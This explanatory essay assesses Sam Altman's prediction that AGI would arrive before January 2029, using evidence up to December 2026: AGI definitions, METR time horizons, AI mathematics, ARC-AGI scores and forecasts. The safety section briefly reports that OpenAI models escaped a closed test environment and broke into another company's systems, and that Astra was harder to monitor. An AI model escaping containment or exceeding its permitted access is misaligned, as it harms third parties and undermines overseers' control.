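As far as the published terms show, nobody is now formally responsible for deciding whether OpenAI has built AGI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft don't depend on the answer. The remaining incentives are less direct. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without giving anything up, although he also expects grand announcements to feed a public backlash against AI. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say less about AGI. Altman has a small personal incentive to declare AGI before January 2029, because doing so would make his prediction look right.

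### Altman on the word itself

Altman had defined AGI differently in a February 2023 post on OpenAI's website, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition leaves out the Charter's references to autonomy and economic value. Johnson responded to it by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Altman didn't specify in *Reflections* which traditional understanding of AGI he had in mind.

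After the interview, Altman grew steadily more dismissive of the term. In August 2025, when CNBC asked him about OpenAI's new GPT-5 model, he called AGI "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, contrasted this with his confidence in January that he knew how to build AGI. In October he called the term "hugely overloaded". Information Age reported that he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, a podcast episode released on 1 September 2026. Two days later, Brockman ended his briefing by welcoming reporters to the "AGI era".

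Keegan reported in January 2025 that Altman admitted to moving the goalposts. The Enlightened Spectator describes a harsher version of the charge, that OpenAI talked up AGI when it was raising money and backed away when a precise definition might have created legal or regulatory trouble. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, similarly said that calling AGI a useless term was a way for OpenAI to "steer clear of regulation" while it built more powerful models.

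Altman argues that progress is continuous, so the levels are more useful than one dividing line. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along a continuum of intelligence". Some researchers with no stake in OpenAI agree, including Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish AGI as a research field in the 1990s and told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

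The evidence for a deliberate strategy is weak. Altman made the August 2025 remark while OpenAI was renegotiating with Microsoft, but he had already called the term "sloppy" in January, in the same interview where he predicted AGI. He was still criticizing the term in September 2026, months after it had stopped affecting the contract. He may simply find the word annoying. Tegmark's explanation could still be right, since the pressure to regulate AI didn't end when the clause did, but it depends on a motive that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

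The stronger criticism is that Altman made a forecast with a deadline about AGI, a term he considered sloppy. If progress is continuous and the levels are more useful than a single threshold, he could have predicted that AI would reach the level of innovators, or of organizations, by January 2029. He is still accountable for the prediction despite his later complaints about the term, and the fairest way to judge it is by two standards that were public when he made it: the Charter's definition and his own example of the remote engineer.

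## How the prediction compares with events to December 2026

By 6 December 2026, 685 of the 1,461 days in Trump's second term had passed, or about 47%. Altman's prediction could have come true by then, but it cannot fail until the term ends.

### OpenAI's own statements

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many users after a wait of more than two years. The prediction then looked less plausible, though it later looked more so. One model's poor reception is weak evidence about a four-year forecast, but it did make the confidence Altman had shown in *Reflections* seem less justified.

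In October 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by 2028. Both dates fall within Trump's term, and the goals are easier to judge than Altman's prediction because each specifies a job as well as a date. An automated researcher would not by itself be AGI under OpenAI's Charter, since research is only one occupation. But a company could use it to help develop the abilities the system still lacked.

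Altman made much bolder claims in the summer of 2026. In July he said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to a Chinese report on the conversation (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). On another podcast that month he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*). In August he told TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* soon reported both claims in China. Chen's figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI has published no scale that ends at AGI, and the last fifth of a hard problem can take longer than the rest.

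On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", but he was hardly a neutral judge, since he is the chief executive of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI.

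Altman announced on 29 September that OpenAI had reached its intern goal a few weeks earlier, on schedule. As evidence, Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at the company, said on stage that its models could complete more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help (Constantin 2026, *'We now have an AI research intern'*). That is a real achievement, but the models still failed, or needed help, on up to two thirds of the tasks.

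OpenAI had not formally declared AGI by 6 December. On a podcast released that day, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said it was already in the singularity. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, the year Trump leaves office. His deadline for the internal system was still 25 days away. Because he had promised only an internal system, OpenAI could meet that deadline without telling anyone, so the lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that it hadn't.

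### Software engineering

The measurement closest to Altman's remote engineer comes from METR. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 public models were reaching as much as 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

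If the horizon kept doubling at that rate until January 2029, it would reach roughly 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. That would take seven more doublings, which is too long an extrapolation to be very reliable. At half the speed, the horizon would still reach about 330 hours, or two months of work.

A model with a long time horizon isn't necessarily a great engineer, because a success rate of one half is poor for an employee and tasks with checkable answers leave out the work of deciding what is worth building. METR also tried to test judgment. It had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plausible reason for the gap is that developers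 improve models by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

AI could therefore do much of an engineer's programming by late 2026, but nobody had shown that it could do the whole job as well as a great engineer. Some employers would probably have agreed that it was already "AGI-ish", to use Altman's phrase. Progress would have to slow markedly for AI still to fall short of this standard in January 2029.

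### Mathematics and invention

OpenAI has a stronger case that it reached "innovators", the fourth of its five levels. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, a respectable share given that these were research problems, some of them famous.

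One result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, clearly counts as innovation. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.

The proofs don't establish that the model was close to AGI in the Charter's sense. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and OpenAI released many of these with code that lets a computer do the checking. Most paid work can't be checked in a similar way. Within about a week, OpenAI reported both these proofs and a success rate of little more than a third on day-long research tasks. The results may come from different models, but they suggest that AI could be far ahead of people in one kind of work and unreliable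 in another that sounds easier.

### Most economically valuable work

The most relevant evidence for the Charter's definition is missing. OpenAI's GDPval test compares AI with professionals on tasks from dozens of occupations. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI highlighted Astra's puzzle scores at the launch but reported no GDPval result. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, and the company said it could also lay out a circuit board and fill in a draft tax return. The range is impressive, but OpenAI chose the demonstrations itself, and they don't show how often the model makes serious mistakes.

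Surveys of employers and workers suggest that AI was still far from doing most work. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before.

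These figures suggest that AI was not yet doing most valuable work, but they are only weak evidence that it couldn't. Businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology, and the surveys mostly covered people using models weaker than Astra. The figures would be a serious problem for the prediction if AGI meant economic transformation, but the Charter defines AGI only by what a system can do.

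AI is further behind in physical work. In July 2026 Altman expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", when they become useful to the general public, in two to three years, 龙 reported. Trump's term ends midway through that window, which runs from July 2028 to July 2029. If the Charter's "most economically valuable work" includes a large share of manual labour, Altman's account of robotics implies that OpenAI had not built AGI by December 2026 and might narrowly miss his deadline.

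Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales rejected Brockman's claim for a different reason. He told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but a system could fail at such things and still meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires it to outperform people at most paid work, not everything.

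### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In January 2025 Altman's main evidence of progress was o3's score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI, achieved, he said, with "no custom work, just out of the box". But OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training set, according to François Chollet, who devised the benchmark (quoted in Willison, 2024). This was not improper, since the set exists for that purpose, but "no custom work" made the result sound more impressive. Within the benchmark's limit on computing costs, o3 scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, drawing 1,024 samples for each puzzle instead of six, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. The foundation was keeping its grand prize for an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%, and o3 was neither efficient nor open-source. OpenAI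 later confirmed to the foundation that the o3 it released the following spring was a different model from the one it had submitted (ARC Prize, *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*).

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, is much harder. Its simple games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so players must experiment to learn how each one works and what counts as winning. ARC Prize (2026) reported that when the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI systems scored 0.26%.

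Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up, where it carried forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with software that was adapted to OpenAI's models and also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this software, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from few moves, and it called the result a major milestone.

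But ARC Prize would not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, where Astra fell well short. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The main rival explanation for a high score is that the model has seen similar problems before. That explanation is weaker here than it was for o3, because the designers made the games to be unfamiliar. This partly answers Gary Marcus's earlier objection about unfamiliar questions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he accepted that the system was impressive, but he doubted that its skill would prove robust and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

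By December much smaller systems were also doing well on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor and no internet connection. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Progress this fast supports Altman's general optimism, but it also makes the benchmark a poor marker of AGI, since hardly anyone thinks a heavily compressed model on one processor can do most of the economy's work.

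### Forecasts for the rest of the term

The prediction's outcome depends heavily on whether AI is now speeding up its own development. METR studied this question at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, using internal performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

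The estimate is sensitive to method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

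Five days after METR published the estimate, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to move its own forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A few months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at no more than 50%. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

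That last milestone is far more demanding than the Charter's definition, and the date is a year before Trump's term ends. If these odds are right, Altman's prediction is very likely to come true. There are good reasons for caution, since Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on METR's uncertain estimate and published quickly, warning of possible errors in their modelling. Still, Altman's date was earlier than most outside forecasts in January 2025, and by November 2026 some serious forecasters with no stake in OpenAI expected AGI sooner than he had.

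### Agents in the workforce

Altman's suggestion in *Reflections* that agents might start work in 2025 roughly came true. OpenAI and its rivals released agents that year, and programmers used them. But he was early in suggesting that they would change what companies produce. McKinsey's figure for companies that saw any effect on profit had still not risen by August 2026.

Altman's later remarks also indicate that agents began to change how some companies work in 2026, about a year later than he had suggested. When he launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, in September 2026, he said he had been waiting for such a product for years. In December he described startups in which two or three founders direct a huge fleet of agents, and said this had not been possible on such a scale even a year before. An error of about a year would make little difference to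 his AGI prediction, which has two years left.

### Shipping, learning and limits

Altman had named two short-term dangers to Tyrangiel, cybersecurity and biology, and he was right about cybersecurity. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra then became the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The evidence on biology is weaker. Astra set new records on several biology tests, but those tests measure skill, and a model can be skilled at biology without causing harm.

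His remedy, to "ship product and learn", has fared worse. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the models before release, so learning from release would have come too late. OpenAI delayed Astra for extra safety tests and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities. It then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Altman said had done slightly worse on a few evaluations. Learning from products also requires seeing what they are doing, and Fried reported that OpenAI admitted Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models.

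By September, Altman was saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*). According to Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), AI leaders disagreed in November over whether superintelligent AI should ever make decisions for humanity, and Altman argued for keeping humans in charge.

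He went further on the podcast released on 6 December. He said governments would need to limit how far AI could surpass human intelligence, so that people could still understand it and predict what would follow. He was not very confident that a laboratory could start full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, without something going wrong for people. Limiting such self-improvement seemed more important to him than ensuring that everybody could use new models before laboratories used them for automated research. Sanders reported that he admitted this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". In July he had expected the singularity to be "hugely positive".

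OpenAI kept shipping models under Altman, selling Astra to the public within days of its launch and releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Altman also described the limits on how far AI may surpass people as temporary, because he thinks people will get smarter too. Those limits would leave room for a system that meets the Charter's definition of AGI, though strict limits on automated research could delay it past the end of Trump's term in January 2029.
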